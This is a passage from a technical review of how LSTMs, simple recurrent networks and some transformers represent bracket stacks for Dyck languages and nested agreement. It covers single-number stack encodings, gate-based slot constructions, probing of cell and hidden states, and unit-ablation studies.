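Bhattamishra and colleagues also checked a trained Dyck-2 network by using it to generate strings. They started from the empty string, added every symbol that the network marked as legal, and did the same for each resulting string up to a length of ten. The network produced exactly 1,619 strings, which is the number of Dyck-2 strings of up to ten symbols if the empty string is included:

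| Length | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 strings | 1 | 2 | 8 | 40 | 224 | 1,344 |

This test covers every case up to the length limit, whereas an ordinary test samples strings and could miss a rare mistake. It would have exposed any illegal symbol that the network allowed and any legal symbol that it ruled out. A network with only counters would have failed, because it would have generated crossing strings such as `([)]`.

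The test covers very little depth, though, because a string of ten symbols can nest at most five deep, and there are only 63 stacks of up to five brackets. Many of the 1,619 strings may also have been in the training set, so a network could do well by memorizing short strings. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* also uses all Dyck-2 strings of up to ten symbols as a test set. Its training strings could be as long as 200 symbols, so that test measures correctness on short strings, not generalization to longer ones.

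### Storing a stack in one number

Bhattamishra and colleagues chose a depth limit because they proved that a recurrent network with ReLU units can simulate any deterministic pushdown automaton (a finite automaton with a stack) if its numbers can be arbitrarily precise. In their proof, the network stores the stack in the digits of a number, a method that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag introduced in the 1990s.

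Let I be 0 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one, and let v be the number that stores the stack, starting at 0. The two operations are:

```
push:  v becomes v/4 + I/2 + 1/4
pop:   v becomes 4v − 2I − 1
```

In base 4, a push moves the existing digits one place to the right and writes a new first digit, which is 1 for a round bracket and 3 for a square one. A pop removes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left. The table shows this for `([]`.

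| Operation | Calculation | v | v in base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| Push `(` | 0/4 + 0/2 + 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Push `[` | 0.25/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 | 0.8125 | 0.31 |
| Pop `[` | 4 × 0.8125 − 2 − 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The pop restores exactly the value v had before the square bracket. Opening the two brackets in the other order, `[(`, gives 0.4375 instead of 0.8125, so v distinguishes two stacks that have the same depth and the same number of brackets of each type.

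The top bracket is easy to read from v. If it is round, v is at least 0.25 and less than 0.5, and if it is square, v is at least 0.75 and less than 1. The encoding uses only the digits 1 and 3 to leave a gap between these ranges. Because neither digit is zero, v is zero only when the stack is empty.

Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, had already given a similar construction for Dyck languages. For two bracket types, it stores the stack as a base-5 number with the digits 2 and 4. A simple recurrent network has fixed weights, so one unit cannot both divide this number by five at an opening bracket and multiply it by five at a closing one. Korsky and Berwick therefore use a separate ReLU unit for each operation. The current symbol makes the input to the wrong unit negative or zero, so that unit outputs zero and the other holds the stack. The network needs further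 units to record violations, because a string such as `[)(]` also brings the number back to zero.

#### Precision and depth

Deeper stacks need more precise numbers. If two stacks of depth m differ only in their oldest bracket, their values differ by 2/4^m, which is 0.125 at depth two and about 0.000002 at depth ten. Each pop frees the digit that the matching push used, so with a fixed depth limit, a fixed precision is enough for strings of any length. This is why Bhattamishra and colleagues expected LSTMs to do better on long strings if the depth was limited.

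A 32-bit floating-point number can store 12 brackets without rounding, slightly fewer than the 15 or so pushes that Weiss and colleagues estimate. It has 24 significant binary digits, and each bracket takes up two of them. If a string begins with 13 opening round brackets, rounding makes the value after the thirteenth push the same as after the twelfth. Twelve pops then bring v back to zero while one bracket is still open.

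Errors in the network's own arithmetic would cause misreadings sooner. Each pop multiplies v, and any error in it, by four. An error of one millionth at depth ten grows to about 0.26 after nine pops, when only the outermost bracket is left. If that bracket is square, v should be 0.75, but it could be 0.49, which is in the range for a round one. Most of the trained counters for a^n b^n and Dyck-1 were much less accurate than one part in a million.

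The LSTM's equations do not suit this encoding well either. A forget gate of 0.25 can divide a cell's value by four for a push, but no forget gate can multiply it by four for a pop, since gates never exceed 1. The multiplication would have to go through the hidden state and the candidate, which both involve tanh, so it would only be approximate. An LSTM that handles ten levels is therefore unlikely to keep the whole stack in one number. It could spread the stack over several cells, for example with a separate slot for each open bracket. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not determine which encoding their networks used, but they suggest that limited precision or an unstable encoding may explain the failures at greater depth.

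#### Fractal states in earlier networks

The possible values of v form a fractal, a set that contains smaller copies of itself. All stacks with a round bracket on top lie in one interval and all stacks with a square bracket on top in another, and each interval contains a quarter-size copy of the whole set. Whitney Tabor described in 2000 how networks can encode context-free grammars in similar fractal sets of states. In 2012, Christo Kirov and Robert Frank reported evidence that trained simple recurrent networks store sequences in a fractal form similar to binary digits. One-number stacks may therefore occur in trained networks as well as in proofs, at least in networks whose only memory is a set of values between −1 and 1. The precision limit also applies to these networks.

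### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have tested recurrent networks on much longer strings, but the tasks were easier or harder than the one from 2020. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) used a single bracket type and varied the depth limit. It trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on classifying whole strings of 41 to 500. LSTMs averaged 100% with a depth limit of four, 98.4% with six, 89.0% with eight and 82.1% with twelve.

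With one bracket type and a limit of twelve, a network only has to distinguish 13 depths and remember whether the string has broken a rule, so lack of memory can't explain the decline. The training strings may be part of the reason, because a correct string needs at least 24 symbols to reach depth twelve and return to zero, which leaves little room for variation within 40 symbols. Simple recurrent networks did better than LSTMs at the two highest limits, averaging 99.2% and 92.7%, though each average comes from only three runs. The LSTM's ability to count without a built-in limit evidently gave it no advantage.

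Butoi and colleagues' LSTMs had averaged 91% at best on Dyck-(2,3) over a similar range of lengths. These results make the 96.0% from 2020 look less general. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested strings of at most 150 symbols, three times their training maximum, while Pert and colleagues and Butoi and colleagues tested strings more than twelve times as long as theirs. The networks in these last two studies also had to accept or reject whole strings, so the scores are not directly comparable.

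Jiang trained four-layer LSTMs and GRUs on Dyck-2 strings of 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 120. On the longer strings, these recurrent networks did best, followed by state-space models (a newer type of sequence model whose state updates are mostly linear) and then transformers. The networks had to report only the depth, so the task tests counting even though the strings have two bracket types. A linear probe recovered the depth perfectly from several layers of each frozen network, which is unsurprising because the networks had learned to output depth.

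Bracket types matter much more in the task that Takashiro and colleagues used. It allows about 25 million possible stacks, and their 10,000 training strings of at most 40 symbols must have covered less than 2% of them. Ordinary LSTMs began to fail on test strings only slightly longer than the training strings. Unlike the training strings, these test strings also repeated one short pair many times, so their length was not the only difficulty.

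Takashiro and colleagues also built versions of their design around an LSTM that ran several times for each symbol. These versions improved markedly when they added another feed-forward layer, and became competitive with versions built around transformers. The LSTM's gates therefore don't fully explain why ordinary LSTMs fail on this task, because the amount of processing between symbols also matters.

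The clearest recent success on deeper Dyck-2 strings comes from a transformer. In *MapFormers*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) trained one-layer networks on strings of 32 symbols with a depth of up to four. These networks generalized almost perfectly to strings four times as long and, in a separate test, to strings up to eight levels deeper. In one trained network, an opening bracket moves an internal position in one direction and its closing bracket moves it back, with a separate direction for each bracket type. These movements add up, so `([` and `[(` lead to the same position, as they would with one counter per type. A transformer can still look back at earlier symbols to find out which bracket opened last, but a recurrent network has to keep the order of the open brackets in its state because it cannot look back.

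## How LSTM gates can hold a stack of limited depth

Hewitt and colleagues showed in 2020 how an LSTM can use its gates to store open brackets in order up to a fixed depth. Their proof gives explicit weights for every Dyck-(k,m) language, so one can work out step by step what a probe should find in c and in h. They also trained LSTMs of the size used in the proof, which did very well on strings up to twice as long as those in training. Nobody appears to have checked whether these trained networks use the mechanism in the proof.

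### One slot for each open bracket

In the construction, the cell state c consists of m slots of k cells each. Slot 1 holds the oldest unclosed bracket, slot 2 the next oldest, and so on. A slot that holds a bracket of type i has a 1 in its i-th cell and zeros elsewhere (a one-hot code), and an empty slot has only zeros. An opening bracket goes into the first empty slot, and a closing bracket empties the last occupied one.

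The gates depend only on the current symbol and the previous hidden state h, so they must select the right slot without access to the cell state c. The output gate therefore passes only the top bracket to h. The bracket keeps its slot in h, so h contains both the bracket's type and its position.

When a bracket opens, the candidate contains the bracket's code in all m slots, and the input gate lets it into only one of them. When a bracket closes, the candidate is zero. Each gate sums the contributions in the table and multiplies the result by a large constant, so a positive sum opens the gate fully and a negative sum closes it fully. "Top" means the slot that held the top bracket before the current symbol.

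| Gate | Constant | From the previous h | From the current symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, slot 1 | −0.5 | −1 if any slot was the top | +1 if opening |
| Input, later slots | −1.5 | +1 if the slot before was the top | +1 if opening |
| Forget | +1.5 | −1 if this slot was the top | −1 if closing |
| Output | +0.5 | −1 if this slot or the next was the top, −2 if a later one was | +1 if closing |

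Suppose two brackets are open and a third opens. The top was slot 2, so the input gate for slot 3 gets −1.5 + 1 + 1 = 0.5 and opens. The input gates for slots 1 and 2 both get −0.5 and stay closed. If a closing bracket comes next, the forget gate for slot 3 gets 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and erases the slot, while the forget gates for slots 1 and 2 get 0.5 and preserve their contents.

The next table shows how a network with two bracket types and three slots processes `([()[]])`. The code 10 stands for a round bracket and 01 for a square one. A 1 in h stands for tanh(1), or about 0.76.

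| Symbol | Open brackets | c (slots 1, 2, 3) | h (slots 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 10 00 00 | 10 00 00 |
| `[` | `( [` | 10 01 00 | 00 01 00 |
| `(` | `( [ (` | 10 01 10 | 00 00 10 |
| `)` | `( [` | 10 01 00 | 00 01 00 |
| `[` | `( [ [` | 10 01 01 | 00 00 01 |
| `]` | `( [` | 10 01 00 | 00 01 00 |
| `]` | `(` | 10 00 00 | 10 00 00 |
| `)` | none | 00 00 00 | 00 00 00 |

At the fourth symbol, the square bracket in slot 2 reappears in h. It was in c all along, but the output gate hid it while the third bracket was open. The scheme depends on this step. If h stayed empty after a closing bracket, the input gate would respond as if the stack were empty and add the next bracket to slot 1, on top of the oldest one. (A footnote in the paper does close the output gate after a closing bracket, but the proof itself opens it.)

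The output layer can compute the set of legal next symbols from h alone. A closing bracket is legal if it matches the bracket type in h, the string may end if h is all zeros, and another bracket may open unless the top of the stack is in slot m.

Each closing bracket clears its slot in this memory, so errors don't carry over from one pair of brackets to the next as they do in a counter. But the proof assumes gates of exactly 0 or 1. If the forget gate stays slightly below 1, a stored bracket fades a little with every symbol until its closing bracket arrives.

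### How many units the stack needs

With one-hot slots the network needs mk units. Hewitt and colleagues reduce this by giving each bracket type a binary code, so seven bits are enough for 128 types. A single output layer would have trouble reading binary codes alone. If it scores each type by the number of 1s its code shares with the slot, types 0001 and 1111 get the same score when the slot contains 0001. The network therefore stores each code followed by the same code with its bits flipped, as in 0001 1110. The score then counts the bits that match, and only the correct type matches on all of them.

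Each occupied slot also has some cells fixed at −1 so that its cells sum to exactly 1 for every bracket type. The gates can then detect an occupied slot as they did with the one-hot code. Each slot takes 3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 cells, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so the whole network needs 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units.

A simple recurrent network can do the same with twice as many units. It keeps the top bracket in slot 1 and shifts the others by one slot whenever a bracket opens or closes. As in Korsky and Berwick's construction, fixed weights cannot both push and pop on the same set of slots, so the network has one copy of the slots for pushes and another for pops, and the current symbol blanks out the copy that isn't needed.

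For 128 bracket types and a depth limit of five, the sizes are:

| Construction | Units |
|---|---|
| One unit for each automaton state | 34,630,287,489 |
| LSTM, one-hot slots | 640 |
| Simple network, compact code | 200 |
| LSTM, compact code | 100 |

The first row has one unit for each possible stack, which is not quite the fairest comparison. With the most compact general method for turning an automaton into a recurrent network, the number of units grows only with the square root of the number of states. That is still about 186,000 units, before accounting for the size of the alphabet.

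Hewitt and colleagues also prove that no method can use much less memory than theirs. There are k^m different strings of m opening brackets, and each needs a different sequence of closing brackets, so each must leave the network in a different state. Since d units of p bits allow only 2^(dp) states, dp must be at least m log₂ k. This argument depends only on the number of states, so it holds for any update rule.

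In the example, m log₂ k is 35 bits. If each unit holds one bit, a network needs at least 35 units, and the LSTM's 100 are within a factor of three of that. With 32-bit units, though, the argument rules out only a network with a single unit. The "optimal memory" in the paper's title therefore refers to how the number of units grows with m and log k at a fixed precision. (Storing the stack in one number gets around this by using more precision for deeper stacks.)

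Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024) argue in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* that this compactness has little to do with hierarchy. They extend the construction to a wider class of machines with a limited stack, including some that ignore nesting. For example, a network that predicts the next symbol from the last three can keep those three in slots and drop the oldest when a new one arrives. An automaton for this task also needs a huge number of states, and the reduction in size is just as large.

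*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that a two-layer state-space model can handle Dyck-(k,m) by counting instead of using a stack, with a number of units of the same order as an LSTM. A small trained network that closes brackets correctly may therefore not be using stack slots.

### Networks trained at this size

In *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, a blog post about the result, Hewitt writes that the proof shows what these networks can do, not what they learn to do. To study learning, he and his colleagues trained LSTMs as language models with k set to 2, 8, 32 or 128 and m set to 3 or 5. Each network had 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, from 6 to 100 in total.

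A random process generated the strings, opening or closing a bracket with equal probability whenever both were legal. Training strings had at most 84 symbols for m = 3 and 180 for m = 5, and test strings were up to twice as long. The researchers chose these limits so that the longest training strings would, on average, go from an empty stack to a full one and back at least three times. With shorter strings, a network might have succeeded with a shortcut, such as remembering the first bracket until the last one closes.

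The evaluation scored only the types of closing brackets, since a counter is enough to determine when the string may end or when the stack is full. A prediction counted as correct if the network gave the right type more than 80% of the total probability it assigned to closing brackets. Accuracy was averaged over the distances between paired brackets, so that rare, distant pairs counted as much as common, close ones. After training on 20 million symbols, the median error over three runs was below one in 10,000 for each of the eight languages.

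For the larger languages, the training strings contained only a small share of the possible stacks:

| Bracket types | Possible stacks that occurred in training | Stacks in the test strings that also occurred in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 15% | 58% |
| 128 | 0.03% | 31% |

(In one place the paper gives 0.3% for 128 types, but this must be a slip. A sample of 20 million symbols contains at most 20 million different stacks, which is 0.06% of the total for a depth limit of five.)

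Hewitt and colleagues infer that the networks had not memorized a separate, unrelated state for each stack. This seems right, because such a network could not give the correct answer for a stack it had never encountered. Unfamiliar stacks were also common. The process that generated the strings makes a long string with m = 5 spend nearly half its length at depth four or five, and with 128 types, the training strings must have covered fewer than one in ten of the possible stacks at those depths.

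The result shows only that the networks could handle new combinations of brackets, and so must have stored the brackets in a way that carries over from one combination to another. Slots would do this, but so would a stack stored in the digits of one number. Only the combinations were new, since there are just 640 ways to put one of 128 bracket types at one of five levels, and training must have covered each of them many times. No test string went deeper than the training strings. Hewitt and colleagues only speculate that their networks perform stack-like operations, and they leave the question to later work.

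### What a probe should find

If a trained LSTM did use this scheme, linear probes should give different results for its two vectors:

| Quantity | From c | From h |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Readable, as the sum of all cells | Readable, from the position of the top bracket |
| Type of the top bracket | Readable | Readable |
| Types of the other open brackets | Readable, slot by slot | At chance |
| Brackets already closed | At chance | At chance |

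The clearest sign of such a stack would be that a probe can recover the brackets below the top from the cell state c but not from the hidden state h. Depth is weaker evidence, because a probe should recover it from both vectors, and a network that only counts brackets would also encode it.

The brackets have to be numbered from the oldest for the probe, because a position counted from the top corresponds to different slots at different depths. The second bracket from the top, for example, is in slot 1 at depth two and slot 2 at depth three. A linear probe uses the same weights at every depth, so to find this bracket it would need to give slot 1 more weight than slot 2 in the first case and less in the second. It would therefore fail on some stacks even though c contains the whole stack each time. The top bracket is an exception, because a probe can find it by weighting each slot much more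 heavily than the ones before it.

A network could also use slots without hiding the lower brackets. If the output gate stayed open, h would contain the whole stack, and the other gates could find the top as the occupied slot just before an empty one. Recovering every bracket from h with a probe would therefore be evidence against the exact construction, but not against slots in general.

No published experiment appears to have tested a trained LSTM for this pattern. The closest ones all differ from it in some important respect:

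- Sennhauser and Berwick gave their probes c and h together, so their results cannot show which vector held the brackets.
- Bhattamishra and colleagues used c for depth and h for the stack, but they trained the LSTM to make the whole stack readable from h. That training would have worked against any tendency to hide the lower brackets.
- Takashiro and colleagues probed frozen networks, but they refer only to "hidden states", without distinguishing c from h, and they numbered the brackets from the top.

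In the third study, probes of the ordinary sequence models, which included LSTMs, often recovered little more than the top bracket. This alone doesn't show that the LSTMs lacked a perfect stack. An LSTM with a perfect set of slots would give much the same result if the probes used h, and even probes of c could not reliably find its second bracket from the top. The LSTMs in the study probably did lack a perfect stack at that length, though, since they also gave wrong answers.

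Some indirect evidence suggests that the networks trained without a depth limit did not use exact slots. Sennhauser and Berwick could still partly recover brackets that had recently closed, and Yu and colleagues found that closing a clause did not fully restore the network's earlier state. Exact slots would leave no trace of a closed bracket or clause. The forget gate may have erased slots only partly. Alternatively, the network may have counted the depth and kept a record of the latest bracket to open at each level, without erasing anything when a bracket closed. In the second case, the leftover traces would depend on how deep the closed clause had been, which is what Yu and colleagues observed.

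### A test on much longer strings

In 2026, Takashiro and colleagues used a language with 30 bracket types and a depth limit of five, similar to one of the languages from 2020. Their main tests used 1,000 random strings and 1,000 repetitive ones such as `[()()()`, with lengths of up to 2,560 symbols, 64 times that of the longest training string.

The LSTM and the other standard sequence models began to fail on the repetitive strings soon after the length passed the training limit of 40 symbols. These strings require little stack capacity, because the network has to retain only the last of the few brackets opened at the start, but it must retain that bracket for thousands of symbols.

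An LSTM could have learned the slot scheme and still fail just beyond the training length. In the construction above, the gates can detect a stored bracket until its value falls from 1 to about 0.4. With a forget gate of 0.98, this takes about 45 symbols, so the network would make no mistakes on strings of up to 40 symbols. To retain a bracket for 2,560 symbols, the forget gate would have to stay above 0.9996, and nothing in the training strings requires that. Takashiro and colleagues did not report the gate values, so this is only one possible explanation.

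Lack of units is a less likely explanation, because the compact construction needs 70 units for this language and their LSTM had two layers of 512. They also chose each model's learning rate by its accuracy on random strings of 1,280 to 2,560 symbols, which should have favoured networks that handle long strings well.

The amount of training data may explain much of the difference from the earlier result. The networks made 30 passes through training strings totaling at most 400,000 symbols, whereas Hewitt and colleagues used up to 20 million symbols. For the same depth limit, Hewitt and colleagues also used strings up to 180 symbols long, so their networks had to retain some brackets for much longer during training.

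Much larger models can fail in the same way. Takashiro and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained transformer with about four billion parameters, on the same short strings. It remained accurate at lengths well beyond 40 symbols, but at 20,480 it got only about half the answers right on the repetitive strings. That is no better than a model that had lost the bracket before the repeated pairs.

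## Networks trained on an artificial grammar of nested agreement

In "The keys that the man holds are red", the plural noun "keys" needs the plural verb "are", but the verb for "man" comes first. After "the man", a network has to store the grammatical number and order of both nouns, as it does for the types and order of two open brackets. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained recurrent networks on an artificial language with this structure. The networks generalized to longer gaps between nouns and verbs than in training, but not to deeper nesting. The study also recorded which verbs the networks got wrong. These errors are better evidence than an overall score of how the networks stored the nouns.

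### Separate settings for depth and length

The language has five nouns, five verbs and five filler words, and nouns and verbs can be singular or plural. A noun phrase NP and a verb phrase VP that come from the same S must agree in number:

```
S  → NP VP  (probability 1 − p1)   or   NP S VP  (probability p1)
NP → N      (probability 1 − p2)   or   A NP     (probability p2)
VP → V      (probability 1 − p2)   or   A VP     (probability p2)
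```

A higher p1 makes the nesting deeper. A higher p2 adds filler words (A), which have no grammatical number. This lengthens the gap between a noun and its verb without changing the depth.

Nested agreement can be written as brackets, with a singular noun and verb as `(` and `)` and a plural noun and verb as `[` and `]`. A singular noun, a plural noun, a plural verb and a singular verb then make `([])`. Swapping the verbs gives `([)]`, which the grammar forbids. As in Dyck-2, keeping a separate count for each type is not enough to rule this string out, because both counts still balance.

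The language is simpler than Dyck-2 in that no rule puts two clauses side by side, so all the nouns in a sentence come before all the verbs. The depth rises to a single peak and then falls, as in a^n b^n, and the verbs repeat the nouns' grammatical numbers in reverse order.

Lakretz and colleagues set p1 and p2 each to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, which gave nine training sets of a million words each. They capped sentence length and depth at the 95th percentile. Given the grammar's probabilities, this puts the depth limit at two, three or five. Even in the deepest sets, about half of the sentences had a single noun and verb, and at most about 3% reached five levels.

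They trained six types of network to predict the next word:

- the simple recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM
- the ordered-neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM), which has a built-in bias towards hierarchy because some of its cells change more slowly than others and can hold information about larger phrases
- the Stack-RNN and the Stack-LSTM, which have the attached stack that Suzgun and colleagues had used for Dyck languages

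The networks had one, two or four layers of 4 to 32 units. The LSTM the researchers examined most closely had at least 26 units. Hewitt and colleagues' slot construction needs only 12 units for two bracket types and a depth of six, so a lack of units can't explain a failure just beyond five levels.

The test sentences had 1 to 10 nested pairs, with a fixed number of filler words (1 to 16, or 32) between neighbouring nouns and verbs. Each of the 170 combinations had 1,000 sentences. Just before each verb, the researchers checked whether the network gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time.

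### Longer gaps but not deeper nesting

With a single noun and verb, most LSTMs handled longer gaps than any in training. The LSTM trained with p1 and p2 both at 0.5 handled 32 filler words in a row, though its training data had at most 16. The Stack-LSTM trained on the same set scored perfectly on almost all combinations within the training limits, and it also handled longer gaps at depths of up to three. None of the six network types generalized systematically to deeper sentences.

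The LSTMs also did relatively badly on some combinations of depth and gap that were within their training limits. Their accuracy fell faster with longer gaps when the nesting was deeper. This is partly because deeper test sentences are also longer, even though the grammar can vary depth and length separately. With d pairs and s filler words in each gap, (2d − 1)s + 2d − 2 words separate the outermost noun from its verb. For s = 2, that is 2 words at depth one, 26 at depth five and 56 at depth ten.

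The failure of the stack networks is surprising, because Suzgun and colleagues had reported perfect test scores for Stack-RNNs on Dyck-2 in eight of ten runs. The filler words may be part of the reason. Lakretz and colleagues used the published code and list no change to the stack, which blends a push and a pop at every step and has no option to stay unchanged. Every symbol in a bracket string calls for a push or a pop, but a filler word should leave the stack as it is. The Stack-LSTM evidently compensated for this within the training limits, but perhaps in a way that does not work at greater depths. Other kinds of added memory may do better. Altinuc, in *Memory Networks as Neurocomputational Models of Cognitive Functions*, reports that Neural Turing Machines, which read from and write to a separate memory, generalized context-free grammars beyond their training data, while ordinary recurrent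 networks did not.

Greater depth is also harder than greater length for non-recurrent networks. The small transformers in *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) learned nested parentheses and handled longer strings at the same depth, but did not reliably handle deeper ones. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026), a transformer trained only on depths of zero and one scored 100% on flat strings of 1,000 symbols and 0% on `((id))`, which has only five. Adding deeper strings to its training raised its limit to depth seven on purely nested strings, but it could no longer handle long strings.

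### Good at both ends and poor in the middle

Lakretz and colleagues scored each verb separately to see where the errors fell, using two filler words in each gap. On sentences deeper than those in training, most LSTMs still got the innermost verb or the first few verbs right, which the researchers call a recency effect. The LSTM trained with both settings at 0.5 also did well on the outermost verb at depths above five, which they call a primacy effect, but it did poorly on the verbs in between. Other LSTMs, including one trained with both settings at 0.7, showed the same pattern, as did the ON-LSTM and both stack networks. The recency effect was stronger than the primacy effect.

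Different kinds of memory would produce different errors. The table gives the expected accuracy on a sentence with eight nested pairs for networks trained on sentences with at most five. The calculation assumes that singular and plural nouns are equally common and that a network guesses when it lacks the answer.

| Memory | Innermost verb | Verbs in between | Outermost verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counter for depth | 50% | 50% | 50% |
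| One counter for each number | 64% | 66% to 75% | 100% |
| Exact stack without a limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exact stack of five places that drops the oldest noun | 100% | 100% for the next four, then 50% | 50% |
| Stack that loses precision with depth | Highest | Falls steadily | Lowest |
| Trained LSTM | Good | Poor | Good |

None of these memories alone matches the LSTM. Both limited stacks account for the good score on the innermost verb but predict the worst results on the outermost one. Two counters help little with the innermost verb but always get the outermost one right, because only one noun is left by then, as in the task of supplying a string's last missing bracket. So a good score on the outermost verb does not prove Lakretz and colleagues' suggestion that the network had stored the first noun.

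The pattern rules out sentence length as the main cause of the errors. The outermost noun is the furthest from its verb, yet the LSTM did better on that verb than on the verbs in between. Bernardy had found a similar dip with five bracket types and suggested that his LSTM counted the depth and separately stored the first bracket.

Lakretz and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, based on an LSTM trained on English text. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of that network's 1,300 units carry a subject's number past other nouns, one for singular subjects and one for plural. In sentences such as "The boys near the car greet the guy", the network chose the right verb form 92% of the time, but 48% of the time when the plural unit was fixed at zero.

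Other units also encoded grammatical number, but only briefly. The researchers trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from all the units except those two. After a second noun of the opposite number, the probe's predictions reversed because these short-range units now encoded the second noun's number.

With only these two mechanisms, a network could handle the outermost and innermost pairs but could not store a noun in between. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020) give this explanation for the errors on middle verbs in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* They connect these errors with a known error by English speakers, who tend to accept "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", although its middle verb is missing.

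An LSTM trained on Italian made the errors this account predicts. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* on sentences with one long dependency inside another. When the two subjects differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb because it usually gave that verb the number of the outer subject. The study's 61 human participants also made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones, but they stayed slightly above chance.

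### One unit for three nouns

Lakretz and colleagues studied how the artificial-language LSTM stored number by disabling one unit at a time, rather than by training a probe. They did this in the network trained with both settings at 0.5, then plotted the activity of the most important unit. The table lists the units that brought accuracy on a verb below 55% when disabled. Verb 1 is the innermost.

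| Depth | Verb 1 | Verb 2 | Verb 3 | Verb 4 | Verb 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | | | | |
| 2 | none | singular: 23 | | | |
| 3 | none | singular: 23 | singular: 23 | | |
| 4 | none | none | singular: 23 | singular: 4, 23 | |
| 5 | none | none | singular: 23; plural: 12 | singular: 4, 23, 26; plural: 5, 6, 7 | singular: 23; plural: 5, 7 |

No single unit was essential for the innermost verb, so several units must have held the latest noun's number. The outer verbs depended heavily on unit 23. It was the only unit with so large an effect at depths two and three, but there were seven such units at depth five, so storage became less concentrated as the nesting got deeper.

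Removing unit 23 harmed agreement with singular nouns far more than with plural ones. The unit may have stored plural nouns as well. If the network tends to choose a plural verb when it has no information, losing the unit would produce errors only where a singular verb was correct.

The plots of unit 23 suggest that it carried both numbers. At depth three, with two filler words in each gap, its average activity just before each verb differed according to the number of that verb's noun, from the innermost noun to the first. One unit can therefore supply all three numbers in the right order. These are averages over many sentences, so they don't show how reliably the unit separated individual ones. At depth two with 12 filler words in each gap, where the network failed, the unit no longer clearly separated singular from plural first nouns just before the outer verb.

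Lakretz and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of states varies most. The first two components of the hidden state h behaved much like unit 23. After the third noun, that noun's number affected the state most, and the numbers of the earlier nouns had smaller effects. The researchers call this encoding "fractal-like" and suggest that it could be a general way for a neural network to implement a stack.

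The encoding resembles a stack stored in one number, where each push shrinks the trace of older items. Lakretz, Dehaene and King point out that noise in such a code most easily corrupts the oldest noun.

This makes the good results on the outermost verb harder to explain. A fractal code alone predicts that this verb should be the hardest. The explanation from the English network doesn't fully fit either, because it relies on a long-range unit that can hold only one noun, while unit 23 held three. At depths above five, the LSTM must have stored the first noun in some other way or inferred by elimination whether it was singular or plural. The first principal component of the cell state c moved like a counter, which would help the network detect when the last verb was due. But the researchers disabled units only at depths up to five, so their results don't show what carried the first noun in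 deeper sentences.

Giving the network a middle verb with the wrong grammatical number could test for elimination. A network that relied on counters would subtract from the wrong counter and get the outermost verb wrong too, while a network that had stored the first noun separately would not.

### A limit that follows the training data

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that none of the networks learned the recursive rule, although the networks show how nested structure can be handled up to a limit. The errors on middle verbs support this conclusion better than the low scores at greater depths do, because an exact stack that ran out of room would have produced different errors. The conclusion is less certain for depths within the training range, where the Stack-LSTM was almost perfect and unit 23 supplied three numbers in the order a stack would.

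LSTMs trained on deeper sentences also did better on deep tests. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues later argued in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) that shallow training data can't be the only reason recurrent networks struggle with recursion. Some of these networks had trained on five levels of nesting, while ordinary text rarely goes beyond two, and they still failed on deeper sentences. Their failure shows that training on a few levels is not enough to produce a general rule. Training on more might still help, since sentences with five levels were rare even in the deepest training sets, and nothing in those sets required a sixth place in memory.

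The same paper tested GPT-2 transformers on English. They made almost no errors on the inner verb when it directly followed its subject. When a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" separated the two, accuracy fell below chance if the inner subject was singular and the other nouns were plural. Larger models have since done much better. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews tests in which a large language model, given a few example sentences, outperformed people on almost all nested agreement structures.

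## Changing the count inside a running network

The LSTM trained on nested agreement relied on unit 23, because disabling that unit brought its choice of verb close to chance after many singular nouns. Plots and probes cannot establish this kind of reliance. A probe has its own weights, so it may read a quantity from parts of the state that the network's output layer does not use. For example, it could recover string length from the length-tracking units that Suzgun and colleagues found, although the network did not need length.

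A quantity is decodable if a probe can recover it, and used if the network's output depends on it. Testing whether a quantity is used requires an intervention. The simplest is to remove part of the network, as Lakretz and colleagues did when they disabled single units in an LSTM trained on English. Removal can show that a network depends on a unit, but not what the unit stores, and the network may also fail because the edit damaged something else. A more specific test replaces one value with another. If a network uses a count, changing that count from 2 to 5 should make the network behave as if the count were 5.

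### Counting out responses

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran this test on GRUs, LSTMs and transformers. Their task comes from a study of people whose language lacks number words. The network reads some demonstration tokens (D) and a trigger (T), then must produce the same number of response tokens (R) and an end marker. A string with three demonstrations is `DDDTRRR` plus the end marker, so the language is in effect a^n b^n with the trigger in the middle.

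The number of demonstrations ranged from 1 to 20, and the training strings left out counts of 4, 9, 14 and 17. The multi-object version had three kinds of demonstration token, and the single-object version had one. The same-object version used the same token for demonstrations and responses, so the network had to remember whether the trigger had appeared to determine whether a token should raise or lower the count.

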